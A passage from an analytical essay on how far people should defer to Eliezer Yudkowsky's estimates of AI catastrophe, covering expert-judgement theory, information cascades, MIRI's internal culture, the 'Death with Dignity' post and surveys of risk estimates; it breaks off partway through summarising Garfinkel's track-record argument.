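A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but he can watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Anyone can make this comparison for AI risk, since Yudkowsky and his critics have argued in public for years. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because a well-coached witness has them too. Yudkowsky is a gifted writer who has made a career of explaining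 things, so readers should probably discount his fluency somewhat.

**Agreement from other experts.** It seems obvious that a view held by a hundred experts deserves more belief than a view held by one. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X be the guru and Y a follower. The force of their joint agreement on H is

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

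If the follower, Y, always copies the guru, X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only 40% of the time, if he is no more likely to do so when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

In the earlier example, the first endorsement raises the reader's confidence from 20% to 50%. A second one that was equally good and independent would raise it to 80%, while a reflector's would leave it at 50%. Someone who read the guru critically might agree with him 90% of the time when he was right and 60% of the time when he was wrong, and that person's endorsement would raise her confidence from 50% to 60%. So the agreement of a rationalist who learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky can still be useful evidence if he would have noticed a bad argument,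 though outsiders usually can't tell whether he would have.

Hinton's worry comes much closer to an independent endorsement, though not of near-certain doom.

Other experts' appraisals, including credentials, are weak evidence of expertise on AI risk. Yudkowsky is self-taught, and the field has few agreed tests on which to base a credential. Hinton has about as many honours as a scientist can have, but he earned them by getting neural networks to work, which takes a different skill from predicting what a much smarter successor to those networks would do.

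**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People on every side of the AI debate have interests too. AI companies make money from the technology, and MIRI's staff have built their careers and fundraising on the belief that it is deadly. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, because agreement among colleagues is then no check on it. People who think AI risk is silly mostly don't go into AI safety, so the people who know the field's arguments best are not a random sample of those who could have judged them.

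Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can get. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has some special knowledge, even if the novice doesn't share it. People can't wait to see whether Yudkowsky is right about human extinction before deciding whether to defer to him, so they have to judge him by his other forecasts, and they disagree about which ones count.

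Goldman concluded that novices' prospects were mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It grants that Goldman and his successors had good reasons for having novices assess the experts rather than the issue, but doubts that this reliably leads novices to a better justified judgement. On AI risk, this pessimism seems about half right. A novice can use Goldman's list to learn that the worry is respectable, but it won't help her much in deciding whether the right probability is 5% or 95%.

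### The case for modesty and Yudkowsky's case against it

Lewis goes much further than Goldman. He thinks that on nearly every question you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge, and believe what an idealized consensus of experts would believe. He called himself "immodestly modest" in a later conversation with Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, recorded in *Trusting experts*.

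In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book he released online in late 2017, around the time Lewis's essay appeared, Yudkowsky attacked a broader family of views like Lewis's, which he called "modest epistemology". When Lewis posted the essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one reader wanted the site to feature it but worried that people would mistake Lewis's strong version for all that Yudkowsky meant by the term. Still, the book contains fairly direct answers to most of Lewis's premises.

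Lewis first argues from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice have shared all their reasons and still disagree about the tree. An outsider who knew only that they were equally good judges would split the difference, and over ten thousand trees he would do better that way than by siding with either. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally good judges, so each should split the difference too and give no extra weight to their own judgment.

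Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this for real equals. He describes spending two months with his colleague Anna Salamon on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. Salamon had wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. He overruled her, the script failed, and he learned to hesitate before disagreeing with her once she had heard his reasons. But he denies that he should presume equality with people in general. He argues that he has studied how reasoning goes wrong and practised doing better, and that a good reasoner should use all available evidence, including evidence about himself.

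Defenders of epistemic modesty reply that any crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky thinks this argument would also justify absurd conclusions. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake, so if you can't use the details that distinguish your situation from theirs, you should now think there is about a one-third chance that you are asleep. By the same reasoning, a newly built superintelligence would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since so many patients have believed they were superhumanly intelligent.

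These good jokes make a fair objection to ignoring evidence about yourself. They are a weaker objection to Lewis's view, since he wants people to weigh judges by their ability and allows that some are much better than others. He asks anyone who overrules the experts, "How are you better?" He expects the usual answers to fail, because a bias that affects economists probably also affects amateurs who read about economics. A reader of the Sequences who has learned the names of many biases has some reason to think he is better, but it isn't a strong one until somebody has compared his results with other people's.

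Lewis's next premise is that the probability you assign already reflects your reasons. If Adam averages his 0.8 with Beatrice's 0.4 and then raises the result because the leaves look so much like oak leaves to him, he has counted the leaves twice. Lewis thinks your own reasons may not matter at all when you have a real expert's opinion, just as someone who has read an atomic clock learns nothing more about the time from a sundial.

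Yudkowsky and Lewis apply screening off in opposite directions. Yudkowsky says a full argument makes the expert's opinion redundant, while Lewis says a good enough expert's opinion makes your view of the argument redundant. Probability theory allows both. They disagree about whether ordinary readers have usually checked the argument properly, and on AI risk it's hard to believe that many have.

Lewis also appeals to the wisdom of crowds. If people's errors are independent, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred people's average is ten times as accurate as one person's guess. Yudkowsky asks why modest people then don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. One of them answered "Just no", and Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who may say that about God may say it about other things. Lewis accepts the challenge and puts the probability that God exists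 at about 10%. He discounts the billions of believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently. That's a reasonable answer, but it weakens the appeal to crowds considerably, since he now has to investigate how a group came by its belief before he can count its numbers as evidence.

Yudkowsky's main contribution in the book is a theory of when to expect an institution to be right. He wouldn't try to outguess the price of a big company's shares, because thousands of clever people make money by correcting any error. But nobody at the Bank of Japan earned a bonus when Japan's economy grew, and no outsider could profit by fixing the bank's policy, so he felt free to believe bloggers who said the bank was printing too little money. Similarly, after ordinary light boxes failed to treat his wife's severe winter depression, he hung up 130 light bulbs without worrying much about why doctors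 hadn't suggested it.

Lewis replies that showing that experts have bad incentives doesn't show that you would do better. Drug companies want to sell drugs, but a drug that works is easier to sell. A commenter on the book pointed out that the Japanese example is hardly immodest, since Yudkowsky was relying on economists with good records. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the book, that a sloppy reader who applies his method will find broken institutions everywhere and end up dismissing physicists on the Higgs boson.

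Lewis acknowledges problems with his strong version of modesty. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept it, so by his own rule he should apparently give it up. He suggests exempting modesty from itself, and admits that this is inelegant. He also worries about picking the right experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Choosing between them required knowing that the question was about physics. With AI, a modest person has to decide whether the relevant experts are those who build the systems, those who study alignment or those who are good at forecasting, and that choice largely determines what they conclude.

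Yudkowsky and Lewis both ultimately appeal to results. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming everyone else. Lewis has looked at the most admired contrarians and thinks that, like venture capitalists, they beat chance but are still wrong most of the time. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament, where carefully combined predictions beat almost every individual. Another replied that tournaments cover short-term questions with clear answers, while the disagreement is about other kinds of questions.

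Neither position supports believing in doom because Yudkowsky does. By Lewis's rule, he is one outlying voice among the experts. By Yudkowsky's own rule, a person may overrule the consensus after doing the work, but his having done the work doesn't entitle his readers to overrule it. Lewis thought the community's actual mistake was to preach independence while showing "fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders, which combined the faults of arrogance and deference.

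### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Charlie's mistake about the oak tree came from not knowing that Beatrice had adjusted her number. In an economic model, a group can go wrong even when nobody makes that mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people deciding one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue that is probably right, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues. This is the standard model of a deference cascade, a chain in which people copy people who were themselves copying.

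Suppose two options start out equally likely to be right and each person's clue is right 70% of the time. The first person follows her clue. The second can infer her clue from her choice, so if his own clue disagrees, the two options are again equally likely to be right. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) uses a version of the model in which he then follows his own clue, which simplifies the calculation.

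| First two clues | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone after them chooses correctly |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone after them chooses wrongly |
| One of each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The two cancel out and the third person starts afresh |

If each person's clue is right 70% of the time, the first two people agree in 58% of cases (0.49 + 0.09), and in about 16% of those cases they are both wrong. When they agree, the third person sees two clues for the same answer. These outweigh her own clue even if it points the other way, so it is rational for her to copy them. But because she would have copied them whatever her clue was, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. A thousand people can therefore agree on the basis of only two clues, though they would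 almost never have been wrong if they had pooled all their clues.

In the 1992 paper, the second person tosses a coin if undecided. This makes agreement between the first two people less informative, and the share of wrong cascades rises to about 25%.

The model fits Yudkowsky's situation better if the first person is somewhat better informed than the rest. The 1992 paper noted that a few early individuals can have a disproportionate effect. If the first person is right 80% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second person should copy her even when his own clue disagrees, because hers is better. So should the third, and the cascade begins after one choice. The group ends up wrong 20% of the time, compared with 16% when the first person is no better informed than the rest. The group does worse with a better-informed leader going first because nobody else's information comes out.

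People behave roughly like this outside the model too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes patients who refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused. It also describes an experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' wrong choices over their own information.

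Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse one. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) proved that wrong cascades can be avoided if people occasionally act on their private information alone, and that this can become steadily rarer. In the best policy they found, the person at position t does so with a probability proportional to 1/t, and the chance of error shrinks at the same rate.

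Unlike the people in the model, some rationalists write down their reasons. According to the 2021 review, when everyone can see everyone else's clues, the group's information keeps growing and people eventually settle on the right answer. A LessWrong user who posts a 5,000-word argument shows at least part of his clue. But many more people only take a job, make a donation or mention a number at a party, and their friends see what they chose and have to guess why.

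## How his standing shaped beliefs at MIRI and among rationalists

Someone who says at a party that AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone may have worked through Yudkowsky's arguments, taken his word for it, or been worried before they ever heard of him. Only some of these people are deferring to him, and the claim alone doesn't show which ones.

### Four routes to the same belief

The most respectable way for a founder's belief to spread is by argument. Readers check the reasons as well as they can and change their minds, as they would have if a stranger had written the essay.

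Yudkowsky gets more attention than most writers on AI risk, and this can skew beliefs even among readers who judge every argument fairly. Suppose there are ten good arguments for doom, each of which doubles the odds, and ten good arguments against it, each of which halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and reads all twenty ends at even odds. If she reads only eight of the arguments for doom and two of those against, she ends at 64 to 1 for doom, or over 98%, without having deferred to anyone. She ought to allow for having seen a lopsided sample, but that's hard to do without knowing how lopsided it is.

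Selection can produce agreement without changing anybody's mind. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read LessWrong and to apply to MIRI, and MIRI is more likely to hire them. People who find that worry silly leave or never join.

The remaining route is deference, where people move towards Yudkowsky's view because it is his. Each route should leave its own traces.

| Route | What you would expect to find |
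|---|---|
| Persuasion | People can defend the view themselves, and a good rebuttal changes their minds |
| Attention | People know his arguments much better than his critics' arguments, and reading the critics moves them |
| Selection | People held the view before they joined, and doubters stayed away or left |
| Deference | People move when they learn his opinion, even if they learn no new reason for it |

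The cleanest test for deference would be to show people the same essay with or without Yudkowsky's name and ask for their p(doom) before and after reading it. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence consists of reactions to posts, recollections and small surveys. Deference, hiring and persuasion also reinforce each other. An institute can end up hiring people who tend to defer, and someone persuaded by a good argument at nineteen may trust its author about everything else by twenty-five.

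### "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. The essay is the nearest thing to a test of deference to him, because it had a large effect even though it expressed an extreme opinion and gave few new arguments.

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew it. He thought the plans of Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, had no chance of working in time. He expected Chris Olah's attempts to read what goes on inside neural networks to produce, at best, a speculative warning that managers would find sensible reasons to ignore. If the more careful companies held back, he predicted, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. Since he considered survival out of reach, he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

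He gave dignity a technical definition, as the log odds of survival. If p is the chance that humanity survives, then

dignity in bits = log₂(p / (1 − p))

so anything that doubles the odds of survival earns one bit. Going from a 1-in-1,000 chance to a 2-in-1,000 chance earns about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%. This gives people a reason to keep working when the chance of success is tiny. The title sounds like giving up, but when an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death without a fight, Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous."

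Much of the rest is advice on how to behave when things look hopeless. He warned people not to assume away an unpleasant fact because it would ruin their plan, since anyone who does this several times ends up planning for a world that doesn't exist. He also told them not to lie to keep others calm or do terrible things for the sake of some grand calculation.

In one passage Yudkowsky estimated how often clever schemes work. If a scheme seems to you to have a 40% chance, he wrote, it has none. If it seems certain to work "even to Eliezer Yudkowsky", it might have a 50% chance. He didn't derive these figures from anything. A reader who adopted them would be relying on his judgement, which he rated above the reader's in the same passage.

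The date and title confused people. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Rob Bensinger explained that the title was a joke, as was a closing answer in which Yudkowsky half-pretended the whole post was an April Fools' prank. Yudkowsky meant the rest sincerely. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity.

The post deeply upset some readers, and one said it had brought them to tears. A longtime lurker, who had read the Sequences but couldn't follow the technical debate, concluded that most of LessWrong's commenters were telling him he was going to die and should quit his job and take out loans. Other readers objected to the post, including one who wrote that seeing it get so many upvotes "makes me feel like I'm going crazy" and who could not see how it would help anyone.

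A LessWrong post called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* also objected to Yudkowsky's framing. In card games, "outs" are the draws that could still win you the game. The writer found Yudkowsky's framing depressing and thought it would make people less effective, so at least one rationalist felt free to reject his advice in public. The post was less critical of the doom estimate. It granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, but that doesn't show the writer believed it.

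Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* largely because of this reaction to Yudkowsky's post. In a follow-up comment, he argued that since the post contained no substantial arguments, its impact was a sign of "the power of deference". He couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as large an effect.

He is probably right about that, but an unknown author would also have had far fewer readers, and small changes in many readers' views could add up to a large effect. To separate deference from attention, you would have to know how much the average reader's views changed, and whether they would have changed as much if someone else had written the same thing.

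Bensinger objected instead that it was wrong to say everyone took the post seriously "based on deference alone", because readers in April could already draw on hundreds of thousands of words of argument. Yudkowsky had been writing about alignment for more than fifteen years before he and other researchers published long conversations in late 2021 about why it is hard.

Another commenter answered that "deference alone" set the bar too high. People might read the arguments on both sides and then defer to Yudkowsky's weighing of them because of his status, his confidence, his emotive style, or his references to complicated models in his head that he often doesn't explain. This commenter also asked how many people with views like Yudkowsky's had read the 2021 conversations, which were very long and had no summaries. The strength of Bensinger's reply depends on the answer, because someone who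 is reassured by the length of an argument without reading it is still deferring.

Neither Garfinkel nor Bensinger made much of the fact that Yudkowsky had already said nearly the same thing in November 2021, in a widely read conversation that included the phrase about trying to die with more dignity. His standing was the same in both months, so it can't explain why the April post affected readers so much more. The more likely causes are the post's brutal title, which included MIRI's name, and its format as a single essay people could finish. His standing could still explain why either the conversation or the post mattered at all.

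The post also gave some readers news about the state of the field, and changing their minds because of it was not much like hero-worship, even though the post offered them no new argument. One commenter, who had assumed the experts had a plan, wrote that the post and a discouraging report on a particular alignment problem had made them realize "we actually have no idea what to do", and that they would now try to solve alignment themselves. Yudkowsky founded the oldest institute in the field, so his announcement that its research had failed was informative, and it was more believable because it was embarrassing to him. That news alone doesn't justify an estimate of 99%, since other groups were still working on other plans. To reach that number, readers also needed Yudkowsky's verdict on everyone else's work.

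Yudkowsky published a fuller case two months later in *AGI Ruin*, so anyone who changed their mind in April did so without that list of reasons. One commenter in the deference debate read *AGI Ruin* closely because Yudkowsky wrote it, but may still have judged it entirely independently.

Garfinkel wrote that deference to Yudkowsky significantly influences many people's views, directly and indirectly, and Bensinger replied that he agreed. As a MIRI employee, Bensinger had reason to resist that conclusion, so his agreement is better evidence for it than the reaction to any one post.

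### Whose judgement counted at MIRI

Jessica Taylor did research at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and later published a critical account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). It begins with her joining MIRI almost entirely because of views she already held. She had independently worked out or discovered many of the ideas in the Sequences, including some about minds and decision theory, and she chose MIRI over a better-paid job at Google because alignment seemed more important.

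Taylor did disagree with the people around her on one question. She thought human-level AI probably wouldn't arrive soon, and people put a lot of effort into changing her mind. One unnamed person in the community, who may not have worked at MIRI, told her that to believe this, she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. Meta-rationality here means something like knowing how far to trust your own reasoning and other people's. This was an unusually plain demand for deference. It was also a version of the modesty argument that Yudkowsky attacked in *Inadequate Equilibria*, and Taylor later added a note that he would "aggressively disagree" with it.

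Another story concerns Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, who was discussing the strengths and weaknesses of various leaders' thinking. According to Taylor, Anna Salamon, who then ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), complained that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to be worried that people would stop agreeing on who the leaders were and then find it harder to act. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar was prompting downvotes and no upvotes. On Taylor's account, trust in Yudkowsky was a tool for coordination, almost regardless of whether he had earned it, whereas on Salamon's it was an opinion like any other, which people should form from balanced evidence. There is no way to settle now which she meant, and because Salamon worked for CFAR, neither version shows what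 MIRI wanted from its staff.

Taylor also recalls several people saying that there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky. But they could have believed this and still thought his forecasts were poor. Taylor herself considers him a historically important philosopher, though less so than Kant or Turing.

Taylor guessed that MIRI wouldn't have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgement over an organization's story about itself. She was guessing at other people's motives, and Evan Hubinger's public challenge to *AGI Ruin* while working at MIRI counts against her guess. MIRI's own description of whom it wanted suggests a subtler filter. It said it would be crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas seemed to its leaders to have a "shred of hope". It also wanted people who could grasp the heart of an idea without much help from Yudkowsky and then develop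 it without constant correction. Such people wouldn't be deferring to him, but because he thought almost every existing approach was hopeless, those who saw hope where he saw none were at a disadvantage, and those who got through would tend to share his view of the problem.

Once at MIRI, researchers officially had a good deal of freedom. In the comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger said that researchers did not need either man's approval to choose their direction, and that MIRI did not dictate anyone's p(doom). Taylor had described Soares as often talking about the need for a plan to secure the whole future, perhaps with a small group in charge. After Soares replied with a correction, she added a note that the small group didn't have to be MIRI and that the plan was only an example.

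Secrecy made this freedom harder to use. MIRI adopted its policy of keeping research private by default in 2018, but Taylor says that a year earlier many of her colleagues were already on secret projects she knew almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, but to go to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. The executives therefore knew much more than anyone else about how the research was going, and a researcher who wanted to know whether MIRI as a whole was making progress had to rely on what the executives said.

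People also discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post on when advanced AI might arrive, because they thought an open conversation among rationalists would make it arrive sooner. As a result, readers didn't see a dissenting estimate and would have overestimated how much people agreed, which can start a deference cascade.

In December 2020 Soares announced that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Leaders of a small institute have to make such decisions, and these two knew the work well, but outsiders couldn't check their judgment because MIRI had published so little of the research. So when Yudkowsky wrote sixteen months later that MIRI had not solved alignment, even a sceptical reader had to defer to him on how close it had come.

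Taylor also shows that MIRI's beliefs could change for other reasons. At a conference in early 2017, an attendee joked that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher, whom Taylor doesn't name, was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 15 years, and leaders at MIRI and CFAR shifted toward this view too. One person noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter, so he decided to make the rest of the change at once. This is sound in principle, since someone who can predict which way the evidence will push them should already have moved. But it lets people update on evidence they haven't seen, and a persuasive colleague could produce the same trend in their estimates.

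### Did Soares make up his own mind?

How Soares formed his views matters more than how any other staff member did, because he ran MIRI for eight years, wrote most of its mathematical agenda and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. If he became nearly certain of AI catastrophe on his own, Yudkowsky's view has a serious second supporter.

There is some evidence that Soares formed his own estimate. The Financial Times reported in 2014, before he became MIRI's executive director, that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to Bensinger, his hopes later rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he found important people in the field more cooperative and better informed than he had expected. They fell again when the political situation got worse, and fell separately when he decided that those people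 were less capable than he had thought. Soares was reacting to people he had met and events he had followed, which he would have had no reason to do if he had simply copied Yudkowsky's number.

Nobody is likely to become MIRI's director without being worried about AI, because the board would hardly appoint someone who thought alignment was easy, and such a person would hardly want the job. If the director would agree with MIRI's founder whether or not the founder was right, outsiders can't treat their agreement as evidence that the founder is right.

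But someone who put the risk at 30% would also have an excellent reason to run MIRI, so selection explains why its director is worried much better than it explains why he is almost as gloomy as Yudkowsky. Soares could have become that gloomy by trying to solve the problem and failing, or through years of conversation with one very confident colleague. Bensinger says the two men went together from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", which would fit either. The 2014 figure doesn't help much in deciding between the two explanations, since Soares knew Yudkowsky's arguments well by then.

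MIRI's leaders later received separate research budgets, which suggests that Soares was used to disagreeing with Yudkowsky. His agreement seems to deserve some weight, though much less than that of an equally able researcher who had never worked with Yudkowsky.

### What the 2021 survey found

In May 2021 Bensinger asked people who worked on long-term AI risk for numerical estimates of that risk, and he published the results as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied.

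Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In one, the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. Neither is quite p(doom), because the future could fall far short of its potential without humanity going extinct.

| | Too little safety research | AI not doing what its deployers wanted |
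|---|---|---|
| Mean, all respondents | about 30% | about 40% |
| Median, all respondents | 20% | 30% |
| The five who gave MIRI as their affiliation | not reported separately | 66%, 70%, 70%, 96%, 98% |

The five MIRI answers average 80%, and the others average roughly 35%, so people at MIRI were much more pessimistic than the rest of a field that was already worried. We would expect that gap from any of the four routes.

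The spread within MIRI is more informative. Someone at 66% gives odds of about 2 to 1 and someone at 98% gives 49 to 1, so their odds differ by a factor of about 25. Three of the five thought there was at least a 30% chance of avoiding the outcome. This is good evidence that a person could work at MIRI without adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and could tell a MIRI colleague so.

Only five respondents identified themselves as working at MIRI, though Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people there. If the other twelve had all answered 30%, like the median respondent, the average for the team would have been about 45%. If they had answered like the five who replied, it would have been 80%. Seventeen respondents gave no affiliation, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too. The survey also asked only for current estimates, not what people believed before they joined, so it can't distinguish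 selection from deference.

Bensinger warned that his working at MIRI might have affected who replied to his survey and what they said. A survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett from around the same time gives some reason to take this seriously. They asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, which should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's, but the answers were lower, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. The two surveys defined catastrophe differently, so the difference can't be confidently attributed to Bensinger's employer.

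He had also claimed since 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question. Only 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought the field had changed in the meantime, but admitted that he should have hedged more. People at MIRI can easily make this mistake because their colleagues are not representative of the field.

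### LessWrong's readers

MIRI is tiny, and most rationalists have never worked there. The usual source on rationalists is LessWrong's volunteer census. It had 279 respondents in 2024, half as many as the year before and far fewer than the 3,083 in 2016. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) calls the demographic data "our best view" of who is in the community.

The surveys show that Yudkowsky's fiction still draws many people to LessWrong. In 2024, 22% of respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, more than through any other source, nearly ten years after he finished it. Among people who had joined within the past year, the figure was 19%, just behind Scott Alexander's blog. Only 15% of all respondents worked in or studied AI. Most of the others would struggle to check a claim about how training shapes an AI's goals, so they have to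 trust somebody on the technical parts.

The census is less useful for comparing LessWrong's p(doom) with Yudkowsky's. Its respondents are volunteers, and an average would hide whether readers cluster around one figure or split into camps. It also can't easily separate cause from effect. When the 2024 organizer found that people who had been to CFAR workshops felt more comfortable with certain reasoning techniques, a reader asked whether the workshops had taught them the techniques or had attracted people who were already comfortable with them. The organizer conceded that he couldn't tell. Members of a push-up club can do more push-ups than other people, he wrote, but people who like push-ups are also more likely to join. Similarly, reading the Sequences may lead people to fear AI, or people who already fear AI may be more likely to read them. The 2025 census also invited members of neighbouring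 communities as a rough control group, which would help somewhat if they resembled rationalists in everything except having read Yudkowsky.

In a February 2026 survey of people in the existential-risk community, the 59 public respondents gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Yudkowsky once gave a reporter a figure of 99.5%. That is odds of 199 to 1, about 600 times higher than the survey median's odds of 1 to 3. If people who think about these risks for a living were deferring to him heavily, their estimates should be much closer to his. His writing may still have raised their estimates.

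### Sempere and the Bay Area

Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, made the best-known case that social forces inflate these numbers in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought that a 70% or 80% chance of AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was probably wrong. Part of his explanation was that a community of clever people had spent years looking for reasons to fear AI, while no community had put the same effort into looking for reasons not to. A newcomer may therefore find the case for doom more developed only because more work went into it. The sample of arguments is again lopsided, but here reading more widely doesn't fix it, because the missing arguments don't exist yet.

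Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where MIRI and much of the field are based, often raise their estimates of the risk, and he took this as a sign of unhealthy social pressure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, and Soares had argued that this method is biased towards low answers. Sempere felt pressure in his own circle to treat Soares's argument as having settled the matter, though he wanted to count it as one consideration among several.

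Bensinger agreed that Soares and Yudkowsky had debunked the idea that breaking a risk into stages is a generally reliable method. But he said "debunked" was too strong for what Soares had done to the idea that an AI catastrophe requires many separate things to go wrong, and he praised Sempere for resisting any pressure to say otherwise. On selection, he argued that the field was by now fairly old, and that an imbalance of effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. He also thought there was more social pressure in the opposite direction outside the community, where the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. He himself had needed time, and peers to talk to, before he could take it seriously.

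Both accounts fit the Bay Area pattern, as does the possibility that people move there because they are already becoming more worried. Someone who arrives in Berkeley hears more arguments, hears them mostly from one side, meets people who chose to be there and learns what the respected ones think. These influences all begin at once, so comparing people before and after they move can't separate them. Following people who go to Berkeley for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job, would help, but even they would encounter the arguments and the social pressure together.

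Sempere also quoted someone describing CFAR's early workshops as partly an effort to get people scared about AI "in a very particular way" and perhaps recruit them to projects like MIRI's. Bensinger had heard conflicting stories about those years. He had attended workshops in 2013 and 2018, and neither had struck him as dishonest. If the description is accurate, it's evidence of deliberate recruitment, though for a cause and not for Yudkowsky in particular.

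Very little of this mentions Yudkowsky by name. The pressure Sempere described concerned an argument by Soares and came from friends and colleagues. This is how a founder's influence would usually reach people who don't read him, but the same pressure could exist even if the founder hardly mattered any more.

### People who say he hardly influenced them

Some effective altruists doubt that they owe Yudkowsky much. During the 2022 debate, someone suggested that without him the movement might not know much about Bayesian reasoning or the importance of overcoming bias. Garfinkel found this implausible. He had learned about both, and about several other ideas associated with the Sequences, from college classes and popular books before he got involved with effective altruists or rationalists. He pointed to similar remarks by the researchers Carl Shulman and John Halstead.

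This is decent evidence that the movement's general intellectual habits have other sources, but weaker evidence about the sources of its views on AI. A person can learn probability theory at university and still get their fear of superintelligence from Yudkowsky, or from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Garfinkel names alongside him as most responsible for developing and popularizing the concern. People who write long forum comments about deference are also likely to be more independent than average. Garfinkel ended up far from Yudkowsky's view, putting the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage. But he worried about new members, who know fewer of the alternatives, and he had met people who thought Yudkowsky was virtually the only person able to think clearly about alignment.

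One commenter on Sempere's post took a middle position, which they called deferring "at a discount". They read the arguments of people who know a lot about AI and have high estimates, found them fairly persuasive, and then lowered the result because of worries like Sempere's, ending up near 5%. The commenter noted a drawback: people in the Bay Area then have a reason to state ever more extreme numbers, so that listeners who discount them still end up where the speakers want. Another commenter hadn't seen anyone do this, and suspected that 5% was often a polite way of saying "can't rule it out".

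An estimate near 5% can come mostly from deference. Suppose someone's own estimate is 1% and they give Yudkowsky's 99.5% a weight of only 0.05. The weighted average is 0.05 × 99.5 + 0.95 × 1, or about 5.9%. Five of those points come from him, though this person could sincerely say they mostly ignore him. Moderate deference can't bring people all the way to his view, however. Someone who starts at 50% would have to give him a weight of about 0.9 to reach 95%, so those who share his near-certainty have either found his arguments convincing or deferred to him almost entirely.

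## The argument from his track record and the failed early forecasts

Whether anyone should defer to Yudkowsky that heavily depends partly on how often he has been right. Goldman thought past predictions might be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert, and Garfinkel based his June 2022 case on them. He gave six examples. Two were forecasts from around the turn of the century, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, that had plainly failed. Three were judgements that people still dispute, including Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. For the sixth, Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky had never owned up to the other five.

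### Garfinkel's argument

*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People who can't judge the arguments about AI risk for themselves have to give some weight to other people's estimates.
2. There are two good reasons to give Yudkowsky's estimate extra weight. He has probably spent more time on the subject than anyone else, and he came up with many of the early arguments.
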